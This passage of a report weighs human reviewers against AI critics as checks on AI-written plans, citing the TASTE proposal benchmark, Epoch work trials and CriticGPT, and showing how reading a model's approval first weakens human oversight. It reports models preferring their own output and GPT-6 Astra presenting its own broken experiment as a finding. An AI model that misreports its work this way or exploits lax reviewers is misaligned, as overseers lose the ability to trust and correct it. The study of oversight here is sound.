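The models hardly ever criticised a lack of novelty when people did. OpenAI's o1 did so most often, but only about one time in ten. When o1 did raise novelty, people had raised it too in 65% of cases. The two Llama models had the highest precision by this measure, but they mentioned novelty so rarely that their figures may rest on a handful of cases.

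The near-perfect match on validity is weak evidence that the models and people notice the same flaws. Precision is about 0.91 for every model, as one would expect if people criticised the validity of about 91% of papers and the models criticised it almost every time. A critic that complained about validity in every review would score just as well. Two reviews also count as matching if they criticise the same aspect, even if one objects to the statistics and the other to the choice of data.

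To judge novelty, a reviewer has to compare the paper with earlier work that it may not mention. The database plan poses a similar problem, since its fault lies in a fact outside the plan. Models from all three developers were weak on novelty, so a critic from another family would have helped little. It isn't clear whether the models lacked the knowledge or failed to use it. Asking them about novelty directly, with and without a search tool, would help separate the two explanations. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may focus more on novelty.

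More recent evidence favours the models on the overall quality of reviews. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a Harvard working paper that compared AI reviews of unpublished papers with reviews by well-paid experts. An AI judge and former journal editors both preferred the AI reviews in a large majority of cases. The AI judge may have favoured text that resembled its own, but this doesn't explain the editors' preference. The result is compatible with the omissions that Wei and colleagues found, because a review can be more useful overall and still omit a fault that only the expert would notice.

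### Judging research proposals

A test can confirm a bug in code, but many plans have no such test. Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* (2026) measured how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, so the task is close to reviewing a model's plan. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal got scores from four of them, who scored it first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

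The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. A model's choice is correct if it matches the proposal that researcher scored higher.

Baig and colleagues estimated human accuracy from the scores of the two researchers who had not discussed the proposal with the first researcher. For each proposal, they drew one of these two researchers' scores at random, then checked which proposal in the pair scored higher. The result matched the original preference 77% of the time across the 85 pairs that could be compared. A stricter comparison, limited to the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, gave 83%.

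The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 60% at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at its lowest. None of the other models, which came from eight developers in all, was clearly better than guessing. Critics from other families therefore had no advantage in judging Claude's proposals. Even Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the best models on general tests of agents, scored near chance. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the test shows the gap between models and people more reliably than it ranks the models.

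Some of Fable's errors were systematic. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question, which is well below the 50% expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. A critic may therefore judge some plans more accurately if it doesn't see the original request.

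The 77% overstates how reliably people judge proposals in general, because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which someone felt sure and saw a large difference. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs. The models could not set aside pairs they were unsure about. The labels also record preferences, so if the researchers share a mistaken belief about which methods will work, a model that disagrees with it scores lower.

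The discussions showed why people disagreed. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. A second person can often correct such errors. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how widely a technique would work, and 21% from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. Talking may not settle these disagreements, and neither would a model's vote.

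### Models that judge their own real work

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. Graders found that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models that rank highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. The models tended to rely on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

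A model may show self-preference, favoring its own work because the style is familiar. It may also use the same standard when it judges as when it writes. If its standard for a good chart is to include as much information as possible, it will draw a crowded chart and then prefer it to a simple one.

In an earlier round of the same project, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). When interpreting the results, Astra did not recognise the error in its plan and treated these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer who saw only the conclusions could easily have accepted this interpretation.

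The leaders in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. Hong and colleagues removed the task of making basic charts because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Human review is likely to add most on tasks where nobody can define a good result in advance.

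### When the human reviewer depends on the model

A human reviewer's different background is useful only if the reviewer checks the plan independently. Many tools show the reviewer the plan alongside the model's assessment. If the assessment is favourable, the reviewer may look less carefully and so miss the same flaws the model missed.

In the first example in this report, the critic passed 18 of 30 wrong plans. Suppose a person who hasn't seen its verdicts would catch half of those 18, leaving nine. If seeing the model's approval makes the person less careful, so that they catch only a third, 12 wrong plans go ahead. The person is equally skilled in both cases, so the three extra failures come from seeing the verdicts before reviewing the plans.

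The experiments by Saunders and McAleese show that reviewers build on what a model gives them. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often kept them unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. Deleting comments requires some independent judgement, which is why the combined reviews had fewer invented bugs. But a reviewer who mainly edits a list will find few faults that are not already on it.

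McAleese and colleagues also used critiques to recheck answers that one contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second contractor read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave such answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

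The difference between 24% and 6% does not isolate the effect of reading a critique. CriticGPT had first picked out answers it thought were faulty, so these probably contained more faults than the answers in the separate check. The critiques may also have led some contractors to accept faults that were not serious. Isolating the effect would have required giving the same selected answers to other contractors without the critiques.

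Both experiments showed people a model's objections, but neither tested what happens when a model approves a faulty answer and a person reads the approval first, which is the greater danger with a shared blind spot. Wei and colleagues ran a related test with models in place of the human decision-maker. Nine models decided whether to accept papers after reading either AI reviews or the original human reviews. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read human ones. In one case, all nine accepted a paper the conference had rejected after reading AI reviews, but a majority rejected it after reading the human reviews.

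This comparison favours the human reviews because the conferences had used those same reviews to reach their decisions. The example still shows how a decision can depend on which faults the reviews mention. Newsroom America describes no human decision-makers in the experiment, so it is unclear whether people would follow AI reviews as closely.

Fluent writing can also make a critique hard to assess. McAleese and colleagues warn that style affects which critiques people prefer, and that contractors may struggle to verify obscure claims or notice when a critique omits an important problem. Contractors agreed more about which critiques were better when they had a description of a known bug. They also tended to rate their own critiques higher than independent raters did, so models are not alone in preferring their own work.

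Lack of time makes these problems worse, as with Claude Code users who are clicking through approval requests by the tenth one. Adding a second person helps less if both have the same training or find the same parts of a task hard, as the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. A simple precaution is for the reviewer to write down a verdict and any objections before opening the model's critique, then use the critique to look for more faults. This loses some of the time the model could save, so it makes most sense for plans whose failure would do serious harm.

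### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair comparison would give both critics the same information. The contractors in the CriticGPT study could run code and consult manuals, while CriticGPT had only the question and the answer. The contractors still found fewer bugs, so their extra resources cannot explain the model's lead. In other settings, unequal information could determine which critic does better. A person who knows which database is live can catch an error that the plan's text doesn't reveal, and a model with access to the server might catch it too.

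Human and model critics also need comparable time. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. Fable used few tokens and could not search the web. More time might help people and models by different amounts, so a better test would measure each at several levels of effort.

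Expertise is harder to match between human and model critics. A contractor with five years of Python may never have used the relevant library, and the researchers in *TASTE* sometimes scored proposals outside their specialism. Comparing models with average reviewers is right for a company that would employ such reviewers, but it cannot show that models find what the best specialist would. A test with specialists, in turn, gives little evidence about ordinary review.

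A developer choosing between human and model critics can compare them most fairly at equal cost. An hour of a person's time might cost as much as many model reviews, so one human review should be compared with all the model reviews the same money would buy. The budget should include the time people spend on false alarms. Repeated reviews by one model have diminishing returns, so the extra reviews may add less than expected from their number.

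A comparison of human and model critics should use faults that the proposer itself made, and the list used to score the critics should not come from either of them. If people compile the list, anything that only the model noticed is ignored or counted as a false alarm, and the same happens to anything that only people noticed if a model compiles it. For code and database plans, tests and later failures can provide a more neutral list. Researchers could then give each plan to a person alone, a model alone, and a person who has read the model's verdict, and record which faults each one misses. The first two conditions would show how far human and model blind spots overlap, and the third would show how much reading the verdict reduces the person's independence.
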